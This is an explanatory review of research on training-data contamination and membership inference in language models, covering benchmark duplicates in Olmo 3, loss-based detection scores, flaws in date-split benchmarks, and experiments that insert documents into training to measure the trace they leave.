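# Can language models tell when they recognize an item from training?

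## Exposure, memory, recognition and report

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a passage continues. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions on trillions of words of existing text. Much of that text comes from the public web, and so do many of the exam questions, programming exercises and documents that people later use to test the model. Exposure means that an item appeared in the model's training data, at any stage of training, once or many times. Contamination is exposure to an item from a test. A score on questions from the training data can overstate how well the model would do on new ones, and a publisher may want to know whether a company trained a model on its books. Both problems would be easier to solve if a model could reliably report which items were in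 its training data.

MBPP is a benchmark, or fixed set of test problems, made up of short Python exercises. One of them reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", which means taking a list that contains other lists and returning a single list of all the elements. Suppose a model writes a function that works. Was the exercise in its training data (exposure)? If it was, did training on it make a lasting difference to the model (a trace), does that difference change what the model does when the exercise comes up again (use), and does the model truthfully say, when asked, that it has seen the exercise before (report)?

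Exposure can lead to memory, then recognition, then report, but any of these steps can fail. Later training can erase the trace an item left. A trace can also remain in the parameters without affecting any answer, or improve the answer even though the model reports that it hasn't seen the question. A model can also give a false alarm by reporting that it has seen a new exercise. Writing a correct function to flatten a list doesn't establish any of these steps, since many programmers can do that without having seen MBPP.

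### How training puts an item into a model

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. For a passage of T tokens, the average loss is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where the term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gave to the actual token after reading everything before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and a certain one adds nothing. Training works out which way each parameter would have to move to lower the loss on the current batch of text, and moves them all slightly in that direction. So exposure normally has an immediate effect: the passage becomes a little more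 probable under the model than it was a moment earlier. Whatever is left of that effect after all the later steps on other text is the trace. Most methods for judging exposure from outside start from this loss, although a dull and predictable passage gets a low loss whether or not the model ever trained on it.

Developers train language models in stages, and an item can enter the training data at any stage. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example because the institute publishes all of their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pre-training stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens aimed at code, mathematics and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. "Mid-training" has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining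 Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pre-training and the final tuning. Olmo 3's mid-training data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so text formatted like test questions already appears at this stage.

Post-training follows. It is small by comparison: *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, under 1% of pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning the model trains on pairs of a prompt q and a model response r, and the loss counts only the response:

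$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$$

A test question that enters training as a prompt should therefore mainly affect how likely the model is to produce the answer when given the question. A detector that scores only the wording of the question may find little evidence of that training. Olmo 3 then goes through preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses to push the model towards the better one in each pair.

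In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model generates its own attempts at a problem, and a checker rewards them, for instance with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model has no reference text to imitate, so nothing directly raises the probability of the item's wording. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing detectors did little better than guessing on problems that entered training only at this stage. They did find one trace of this training. When they asked for a second, different solution to a problem from the training set, the model tended to stay close to its first one.

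Benchmark items have ended up in reinforcement-learning data by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the Olmo 3 data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning set. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The instruction-tuned model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think direct training on the puzzles is the likely reason. They may be right, but the 4.5-point rise is weak evidence by itself, because the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% during preference tuning, where they found no copies.

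### What counts as the same item

The puzzles in that case were verbatim copies, which makes exposure easy to define. Exposure is harder to define for the list-flattening exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in Olmo 3's mid-training data that does the same job but has different variable names and a differently worded description. It also calls itself on each inner list, whereas the benchmark's solution uses a stack. It is unclear whether a model that trained on this function has seen the exercise.

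Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text an exact duplicate if it contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has the same logical core in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. This broad definition includes a more general problem that the same algorithm solves. Between the two lie near-copies, with a few words changed or a part missing. Whether these count as duplicates depends on the matching rule, so "not in the training data" always means "not found by this rule". OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13 words. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, searched for shared runs of 40 words or more to make sure that their "unseen" documents were not in the training data, and they acknowledge that shorter or heavily reworded overlaps may remain.

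To count semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues converted about 260 gigabytes of text (all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of the earlier training data) into vectors that lie close together when texts have similar content. They then had a second language model judge which of the nearest matches to each test item were real duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, but none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries with a logical solution. Standard filters missed most of the duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicate pairs, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of those and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

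The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because these are beginner's exercises and a large body of Python code would be expected to contain list-flattening functions. The effect on scores matters more. Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

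| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Reworded: trained half / other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

On MuSR, training on reworded stories helped about as much as training on the exact ones, and scores rose just as much on the half of the stories that the model had not trained on. Fine-tuning on texts that were only similar had almost no effect. On ZebraLogic, rewording barely helped, and one heavy combination of changes lowered the score. MBPP is the only case where training on exact copies gave a large gain specific to the trained items, whose scores rose 16.6 points, compared with 2.4 for the untrained items.

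Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" for gains that spread across a benchmark but not to related ones. They show that gains spread within a benchmark more convincingly than they show that gains stop there. Olmo 3 scores 28% on the benchmark they paired with MuSR, where random guessing scores about 24%, so that benchmark was poorly suited to detecting a transfer of skill. Training on reworded MBPP items also raised the score on HumanEval, another Python benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests the model got better at Python.

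They also tested a more natural rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, so they mixed reworded MuSR stories into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples at that rate per story. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the untouched half of MuSR than the same models after clean fine-tuning, which left the stories out. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean run's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The duplication rate was also estimated for MBPP, an easy benchmark with many natural duplicates, whereas MuSR has none.

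If training on some items raises scores on similar items just as much, as the MuSR result suggests, a high score on an item is poor evidence that the item was in the training data. The truthful answer to "have you seen this before?" also depends on whether a reworded version counts, so an experimenter has to decide that before grading the model's reply.

A model's test score can also fail to show that it saw the test items in training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pre-training of four small open models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion tokens. They trained each model once on clean data and once with five copies of the test items from MBPP and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) mixed into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores jumped just after the exposure, then fell until they were about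 level with those of the clean models. When Kocyigit and Yildirim then post-trained both versions on data without any test items, the gap reopened, to more than 2 points in nearly every comparison and 4 points for the smallest model. Anyone testing at the end of pre-training would have concluded that the exposure had no lasting effect. The gaps are modest, though, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs.

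### Recognition, recall and knowing the answer

Suppose the training data contained the exact MBPP exercise and its reference solution, which is slightly odd because it uses a stack and a variable named c_num. A model can solve the problem by writing an ordinary function of its own. If it is given the opening line of the reference solution and continues with the stack and c_num, it has reproduced the item, which is recall. Recognition requires less than recall, because the model is given the whole exercise, including the solution, and only has to treat it as seen before, even if it could never have produced the text from the opening line. Any of these can occur without the others. A model might recognize a puzzle that it cannot solve, if the puzzle circulated without its answer, and a capable model can sometimes complete a passage that was not in its training data.

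Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, measured recognition and recall separately in 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters. Orhan fine-tuned each model on sentences from blog posts too recent to be in its earlier training data. The recognition test paired a studied sentence with a new one and counted a success if the model's loss was lower on the studied one. After a single exposure, nearly all the models did very well, even when the new sentence differed from the studied one by a single synonym, "duty" for "obligation". The recall test gave the model the first half of a studied sentence to complete. No model came near perfect completion after one exposure, though most did after three. When Orhan continued training one of the models on news text, its recall dropped steeply within ten updates, while its recognition held up much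 better.

These conditions favored memory, because Orhan tuned the training settings to maximize it and the test required only a choice between two sentences. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents once into a 50-billion-token stage of a real training recipe. They found that exposure made the documents more probable on average, but rarely by enough to identify a particular one as seen. Orhan's finding that recognition picks up weaker traces than recall probably carries over to real training, but the near-perfect scores don't. In Orhan's test, the experimenter does the recognizing by comparing the model's losses on the two sentences, and the model makes no statement about either.

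*Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) reviews psychologists' long-standing distinction between a memory's effects and a person's account of it. In Endel Tulving's remember/know procedure, people who judge a test word "old" then say whether they remember some detail of having met it or merely find it familiar. George Mandler's example of mere familiarity is seeing one's butcher on a bus and knowing the face but not where one knows it from. People with dense amnesia complete word fragments better when they saw the words earlier, yet fail to recognize those words, so they use a memory they cannot report. People can also misjudge why something is familiar. Larry Jacoby and colleagues had distracted volunteers read a list of unknown names, and the volunteers were later more likely to call those names famous because they mistook familiarity for fame. These findings don't show that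 a language model has either state, but they do give a reason to test whether it uses a memory separately from whether it reports one.

### Counting the errors

Any test of whether a detector, or the model's own report, can identify items seen in training needs both members, which were in the training data, and non-members, which were not. The hit rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of members judged "seen", and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members judged "seen". The two rates have to be read together, because a model that says "seen" to everything scores 100% on both.

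Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict, and the user picks a threshold. The AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that a random member of the training set scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A detector with a respectable AUC can still find very few members at a strict false-positive limit, which is one reason Banaei and colleagues report both measures.

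Someone who holds a single "seen" verdict wants to know something else: how likely is it to be right? That is the positive predictive value. With hit rate h, false-positive rate f, and a share π of items that really were in the training data, it is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 5% of 1,000 test questions were in the training data, a detector that catches 60% of those with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 30 of the 50 seen questions and 95 of the 950 unseen ones. Only 30 of its 125 "seen" verdicts, or 24%, would be right. If half of the questions had been in the data, 86% of the same detector's "seen" verdicts would be right. With the original 5%, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the figure to 76%. Overall accuracy does not reflect these differences, because a model that denies having seen any of the original questions is right on 95% of them.

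False alarms also build up when a verdict depends on many comparisons, as with the duplicate counts for Olmo 3. In a hand-checked sample, the language model that Spiesberger and colleagues used as a judge wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. But it checked 100 or more candidates for each problem, and one confirmed flag was enough to count the problem as contaminated. At a 5.5% error rate, with independent errors, a clean problem would have a 99.7% chance of at least one false flag in 100 comparisons (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰). Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs, and their 76% figure for CodeForces, which they call a lower bound, depends heavily on that second check. The MBPP result is less vulnerable to this problem because about 40% of the closest matches were classified as duplicates, far more than a 5.5% false-flag rate could produce.

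## Judging exposure from how well the model predicts the text

Membership inference means judging from a trained model whether a given item was in its training data. Predictable passages get a low loss even if the model never trained on them, so most methods try to correct for how predictable the text is. These methods need the probability the model gave to each token. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model whose parameters are public, but companies that only sell access often withhold them.

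### Six scores built from token probabilities

The simplest score is the loss L(x) itself, and a lower value counts as evidence of exposure. Many papers give the perplexity, exp(L(x)), which puts texts in the same order. Suppose a model reads the invented sentence "The old ferry carried nine beekeepers across the bay." and gives its ten tokens, counting the full stop, these made-up probabilities:

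| | The | old | ferry | carried | nine | beekeepers | across | the | bay | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Contribution to loss | 1.61 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 9.21 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

The contributions average 2.91, and nearly a third of the total comes from "beekeepers". If training on the sentence raised only that word's probability, from 0.0001 to 0.01, the loss would fall to 2.45. An outside observer would find this drop hard to spot, because the losses of two unseen sentences can easily differ by more than that.

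Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K%, which looks only at the least probable tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, and that a text from the training data is less likely to. If M is the set containing the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, then

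$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x_t \in M}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and a higher value counts as evidence of exposure. With k = 20, the setting they chose after a small trial, the score for the ferry sentence uses only "beekeepers" and "nine". It is −6.91 before training and −4.61 after, a change five times as large as the change in the loss. Min-K% scores also vary more from one unseen text to the next, though, so a larger change doesn't guarantee better detection.

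Neither score allows for a text that is predictable from start to finish. One correction divides the loss by Z(x), the number of bytes the text takes up after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program:

$$S_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{L(x)}{Z(x)}$$

Repetitive text compresses well, which makes Z small and the score high, so it needs a lower loss to count as seen. L is the average loss per token, while Z grows with the length of the text, so long passages score lower than short ones whether or not the model trained on them. A fair test of this score needs members and non-members of similar length.

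Min-K%++ corrects each token separately, by comparing its log-probability with those of the other words the model could have expected at that position:

$$z_t = \frac{\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad \mu_t = \sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})\log p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and σ_t is the standard deviation corresponding to the mean μ_t. The final score averages the lowest k% of the z values. Standardizing matters because a probability of 0.1 is high when the model spreads its predictions over thousands of words, but low when it gives 0.9 to a single other word. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a closely related correction by subtracting a multiple of the model's uncertainty (the entropy, which equals −μ_t) from each token's loss. It also counts only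 the first occurrence of each token, because repeats are easier to predict.

A reference model offers a more direct measure of how predictable a text is. The score is the ratio of two perplexities, which depends only on the difference between the two losses:

$$S_{\text{ref}}(x) = \frac{\exp(L_\theta(x))}{\exp(L_{\text{ref}}(x))} = \exp\big(L_\theta(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

If the trained model gives the ferry sentence a loss of 2.45 and a reference model gives it 2.91, the ratio of their perplexities is 0.63, and a low ratio counts as evidence of exposure. Ideally, the reference model would have trained on all the same data except the item. Few people can afford to train such a model, so researchers usually use a smaller one from the same family. Shi, Ajith and colleagues, for example, compared a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller model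 has often trained on the item too, so the method relies on smaller models retaining less of it.

ReCaLL instead compares the model with itself. It computes the loss on the text alone and then again after a prefix P made of texts known to be non-members:

$$\text{ReCaLL}(x) = \frac{L(x \mid P)}{L(x)}$$

An unrelated prefix should disrupt a model's prediction of a memorized text more than its prediction of a new one, so a higher ratio of loss with the prefix to loss without it counts as evidence of exposure. For example, a training text whose loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2 with the prefix scores 1.1, and an unseen text whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.7 scores 0.9.

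### Why the early results were too good

Few developers publish their training data, so it is hard to find texts known to be members or non-members for testing these scores. Shi, Ajith and colleagues used dates to build a benchmark, WikiMIA, which treats 394 Wikipedia event pages created before 2017 as members and 394 pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. It suits models that were trained on Wikipedia and released between those dates. Across five such models, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for plain loss.

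The labels are sound, but the two groups of pages also differ in date. Pages about 2023 mention people, events and phrases that were rare or unknown when the developers collected the training data. A model would therefore predict them less well than older pages, even if it had never trained on those older pages. An AUC above 0.5 could reflect the date of the text rather than any memory of it. One of the original results is consistent with this. When Shi, Ajith and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the pages, the AUC of Min-K% fell only from 0.76 to 0.74 for one model and not at all for another. They took this as a strength of the method, but it would also be expected if the score depended more on a page's period and subject than on its wording, although a model could also have learned the facts on the page.

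In its best-known application, "Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" concludes that GPT-3 trained on most of the excerpts from nearly 90 of 100 copyrighted books. The detection threshold was set using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023, and the method reached an AUC of 0.88 on them. GPT-3 may well have trained on the copyrighted books, but a threshold learned from old and new books could also flag old books that GPT-3 had never trained on.

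*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, 2025) compares membership inference attacks with blind baselines, which guess from the text alone whether it was in the training data. The blind baselines did better. If a classifier can separate training texts from other texts without using the model, a membership score that separates them doesn't prove anything about the model.

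Michael Duan and colleagues had already removed most of the date difference between members and non-members in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Their benchmark, MIMIR, takes the two groups from the training and held-out portions of the same published collections, mainly the Pile, a large mixed corpus. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2025), Fu, Uzuner and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on detection. They report that both Duan's group and Pratyush Maini's found that loss, Min-K% and reference-model scores performed about as well as guessing on the Pile. They also list a 2024 paper by Matthieu Meeus and colleagues as a critique of each of the three main types of probability score. In their own tests on pre-training data, detection again performed about as well as guessing. They suggest that models may learn the general character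 of their data rather than individual items.

MIMIR's near-chance results may instead understate how much the scores can detect, because many of its "unseen" texts overlapped heavily with text the model had trained on. Duan's group discarded a non-member only if more than 80% of its runs of 13 tokens also occurred in the training data, and the average overlap was above 30% in every domain they measured. Such overlap would make members and non-members harder to tell apart.

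Researchers still use date-based benchmarks despite these objections. Ke and colleagues report that their entropy correction raises average AUC by up to 3.5%, but they tested it on WikiMIA and a set of Stack Exchange posts, both divided by date. A method could score higher on such data by getting better at detecting exposure or at detecting old text.

### A test with matched members and non-members

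*OLMo-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to fix both faults. It uses the OLMo 2 models, which preceded Olmo 3 and also have public training data. The benchmark covers nine kinds of text. Four come from pre-training (web pages, scientific papers, mathematical web pages and code), two from mid-training (GSM8K school maths problems and Stack Exchange questions), and three from post-training. Each kind has about 217,000 tokens from members and about the same number from non-members.

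Shi, Xiang and colleagues chose the non-members first, from the same sources as the training data. Some sources had a held-out portion. For others, the OLMo developers had kept only texts above a quality cutoff, so the rejected texts would have been worse on average. The researchers therefore took non-members from just below the cutoff and members from just above it. For web pages, the average quality scores were 0.01809 for non-members and 0.01811 for members. They then searched the complete training data for every run of 13 tokens in each candidate non-member, and discarded the candidate if 20% or more of its runs appeared there. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of 5.3%. The filter eliminated every candidate from two sources, arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code, so the benchmark leaves those sources out.

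Next, they searched for a set of members that resembled the non-members as closely as possible. A program swapped texts in and out of the member set for up to 10 million steps, keeping the number of texts equal and the total length within 250 tokens, to minimize

$$\text{JSD}(p_A, p_B) + \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B| + |\sigma_A - \sigma_B|}{\sigma_B}$$

The first term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each token occurs in the member set A and the non-member set B. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the sets share no tokens. The second term, used where texts had dates, compares the mean and spread of the dates. The final check was a blind baseline, a classifier trained only on word counts. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for all nine kinds of text, so word counts alone barely distinguished members from non-members. The sets could still differ in word order or layout,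 which word counts don't capture.

They then ran 15 unsupervised methods, which need no labelled examples, and three supervised ones on OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The best unsupervised method was the zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest, with an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 across all the unsupervised methods. The table shows some of their results alongside those from *Fast-MIA* (Takahashi and Ishihara, 2025) for a LLaMA model on 32-token passages from WikiMIA.

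| Score | WikiMIA (split by date) | OLMo-Detect, overall | Pre-training text | Scientific papers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Min-K% | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Min-K%++ | – | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| ReCaLL | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The results differ greatly between kinds of text, which the overall figures don't show. WikiMIA consists of pre-training text, so the fairer comparison is with the third column of results, where the first three scores are more than 0.1 lower. The models also differ, so the gap isn't a precise measure of how much the date split inflated the results. The contrast is largest for ReCaLL, probably because WikiMIA's non-members are all recent, so a prefix of non-members makes other recent pages easier to predict but not old ones. The ratio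 would then separate recent pages from old ones without detecting any memorization.

At a 5% false-positive rate, the zlib ratio identified only 13% of the texts that were in the pre-training data. If 5% of a collection had been in the training data, only about 12% of the texts labeled "seen" would be labeled correctly.

Labelled examples helped little. The best supervised method, a simple classifier trained on patterns in how the loss changes through a text, also reached 0.68 when trained on the same kind of text, but only 0.61 when trained on the other eight kinds. Increasing the labelled share of the data from 10% to 50% added 0.04 to 0.06. A second method, which fine-tunes the model on non-members and measures how much each text's score changes, made the underlying scores worse on average. The third, MIA-Tuner, trains a prompt to get a yes-or-no answer from the model, and averaged 0.55.

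Detectors that use the model's answers rather than its token probabilities did little or no better than guessing. One of them, Tao and colleagues' test, compares a model's first and second solutions, and it scored 0.47 on OLMo 2's preference-tuning and reinforcement-learning data.

Thirteen of the 14 unsupervised methods that Shi, Xiang and colleagues ran on scientific papers did little or no better than chance, with average scores between 0.48 and 0.55. The model had trained on each paper about once, so this agrees with Banaei and colleagues' finding that one insertion rarely makes a particular document identifiable. The exception was EMMIA, a relative of ReCaLL that repeatedly re-estimates which texts make useful prefixes. It scored 0.69 and identified 39% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. The published score is biased upwards because it comes from whichever of EMMIA's four variants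 did best on each kind of text. But if all four were only guessing, the best would be very unlikely to reach 0.69 with 241 papers per group. The results don't show whether EMMIA finds a trace that the other methods miss or responds to some difference between the groups that the matching left in place.

On preference-tuning data, plain loss scored 0.42, so it tended to rank non-members as more likely to have been seen than members. One possible cause is that preference tuning pushes the model away from one response in each pair, which can lower the probability of a text it was trained on. Another is that Shi, Xiang and colleagues had to generate the non-member responses themselves by imitating the OLMo procedure, and the imitation may have been imperfect. Min-K%++ was among the weaker methods overall but the best on supervised fine-tuning data, at 0.72, so no single score is best for every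 kind of training data.

### What happens without the matching

Shi, Xiang and colleagues also made a version of the benchmark that kept the same non-members but drew the members at random from the training data, matching only the number of texts and their length. The labels were still correct and only the resemblance between the two groups changed, so a method that detected exposure and nothing else should have scored about the same on both versions.

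Each method's largest change in AUC was between 0.09 and 0.42, and the direction was unpredictable. On mathematical web pages, where the random members were on average eight years older than the non-members, plain loss rose by 0.29 while the zlib ratio fell by 0.31. Plain loss would have looked like a good detector, and the zlib ratio like one that ranks non-members above members. EMMIA rose by 0.42 on the same pages and fell by 0.17 on scientific papers. A published AUC is therefore weak evidence that a method detects exposure unless the researchers matched the two groups or at least ran a blind baseline.

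An auditor checking a collection of mixed documents has to use a single threshold for code, web pages and exam questions, which have very different typical losses. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues pooled equal numbers of all nine kinds of text, the zlib ratio dropped from 0.64 to 0.59.

### The exception: curated maths problems

The high scores came from math problems. The eight methods with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.88 on GSM8K. On the reinforcement-learning data, they averaged 0.90 on problems from GSM8K and 0.74 on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They averaged 0.59 on everything else. These three sets also explain why detection seemed easiest for mid-training data. Without them, the gap between the best and worst training stages shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06.

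Detection on GSM8K also improves with model size. The zlib ratio's AUC was 0.76 for the smallest OLMo 2 model and 0.99 for the two largest. Shi, Xiang and colleagues confirmed that Olmo 3's training data included the same members and none of the same non-members, then repeated the test on that model. The five best methods scored between 0.95 and 1.00. These scores are more likely to reflect memory than a difference in style between the members, which come from GSM8K's training portion, and the non-members, which come from its test portion. A word-count classifier scored only 0.52, and a difference in style would probably have helped the smallest model about as much as the largest.

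Many benchmarks look more like GSM8K than like web pages, with short questions in a fixed format, often written for the benchmark. A loss-based score might therefore work well on them even though it fails on most documents. However, the OLMo developers deliberately included GSM8K's training problems and repeated them, whereas a test question that leaks onto a web page may appear only once among trillions of tokens. Even strong detection also leaves many errors when contamination is rare. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the zlib ratio identified 96% of the GSM8K members at a 5% false-positive rate. If only 5% of a benchmark's questions had been in the training data, about half of the questions flagged as seen would be false positives.

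Repetition is the obvious explanation for the exception, so Shi, Xiang and colleagues counted how often each member occurred in the training data.

| Members | Average occurrences | AUC of the eight better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 9.0 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| Stack Exchange | 6.0 | 0.61 |
| MATH (reinforcement learning) | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K (reinforcement learning) | 1.25 | 0.90 |

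GSM8K problems and Stack Exchange posts occurred equally often and in the same training stage, but only the GSM8K problems were easy to detect. The web pages occurred even more often. Mathematical content can't explain the difference, because mathematics posts on Stack Exchange scored 0.61 and mathematical web pages 0.57. Shi, Xiang and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters and that duplication doesn't explain the pattern.

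The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is slightly overstated. Each reinforcement-learning item consists of worked examples followed by a problem, and 1.25 appears to be the count for that whole text. The GSM8K problems in those items also come from GSM8K's training set, which the model had already been trained on in mid-training. OLMo 2's data also includes several synthetic maths collections. If some contain reworded GSM8K or MATH problems, the model has been trained on the same content far more often than a count of exact copies suggests. Spiesberger and colleagues found that standard filters miss most duplicates of that kind.

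Uniformity might also play a part. The AUC depends on how large the average gap in loss between members and non-members is compared with how much that gap varies from pair to pair, a relationship that Ke and colleagues analyse for their own score. If the gaps follow a bell curve,

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{average gap}}{\text{standard deviation of the gap}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose exposure lowers the loss by 0.1 on average. If the gap between a random non-member and a random member has a standard deviation of 0.5, as it might for varied web pages, the AUC is 0.58. If the standard deviation is 0.08, because every item is a short word problem in the same style, the AUC is 0.89. The trace would be equally strong in both cases and only the background variation would differ. Nobody has yet tested this on the OLMo-Detect data. A direct test would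 compare the average gap and its spread for GSM8K and Stack Exchange, or insert both kinds of text into training the same number of times, with no reworded copies elsewhere.

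## How strong a trace training leaves

A model can report from memory that it was trained on a text only if that training left a lasting trace. Otherwise it has to guess from the text itself, for example from how old or famous the text is. Low detection scores don't show that the trace is weak, because a detector can miss it. The surest way to measure a trace is to add documents to a real training run and compare the resulting model with one trained without them.

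### One exposure

Banaei and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a mid-training stage. The institute released a copy of the model from between the two stages, along with the exact order of the data. Banaei and colleagues repeated mid-training from that copy with the same data in the same order, but substituted their own documents at 0.2% of the positions. They had arranged these documents in 7,814 pairs of similar source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random to include in training. The institute's final model shows the result of the same training without the inserted documents.

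The gain of a document d is the amount by which its loss is lower in the new model than in the released one:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{released}}(d) - L_{\text{new}}(d)$$

The effect of exposure is the inserted document's gain minus that of its left-out partner, averaged over pairs. The subtraction matters because the left-out documents gained too. Among arXiv papers, which supplied about 90% of the inserted text, those left out gained 0.0421 per token on average. Insertion added only 0.0232 to that, so the papers apparently gained more from the rest of the intervention, mostly training on similar papers, than from being in the data themselves.

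The main results cover 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. One document in each pair was inserted into the training data once, and a search of the earlier training data found neither document. Exposure lowered the loss by 0.0221 per token on average, which makes a typical token about 2% more probable. The inserted document's loss improved more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs, so one exposure clearly leaves a trace on average.

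It is much harder to say which individual documents were in the data. With the released model as the reference, the difference in loss had an AUC of 0.767. That is a better reference than any outside auditor could have, yet at a 1% false-positive rate the detector caught only 3.8% of the members. The effect varies too much from pair to pair: its standard deviation is 0.0309, larger than the average effect. If 5% of the candidate documents were members, the positive predictive value would be

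$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.038}{0.05 \times 0.038 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.17$$

Among 10,000 candidates, for instance, the detector would flag 19 of the 500 members and 95 of the 9,500 non-members.

Some kinds of document are much easier to identify than others. A single threshold has to be high enough to exclude most of the arXiv papers left out of training, which had large gains. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the detector identified 52% of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers. At a 52% detection rate, the positive predictive value in the same example would be 73%. The average effect was nearly the same for posts and papers (0.0251 and 0.0232), but the AUC was 0.962 for posts and 0.718 for papers. This supports the idea that uniformity made GSM8K problems easy to detect.

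The AUC also depends heavily on the reference model. It was 0.745 with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 0.603 with the model from the start of the stage. Without a reference model, plain loss scored 0.519 and the best method scored 0.566. A model answering a question about its own training normally has no reference model, so a report based only on how predictable the text seems would probably do little better than guessing for text seen once in training. A model's internal activations might hold more information than its token probabilities, but Banaei and colleagues did not test them.

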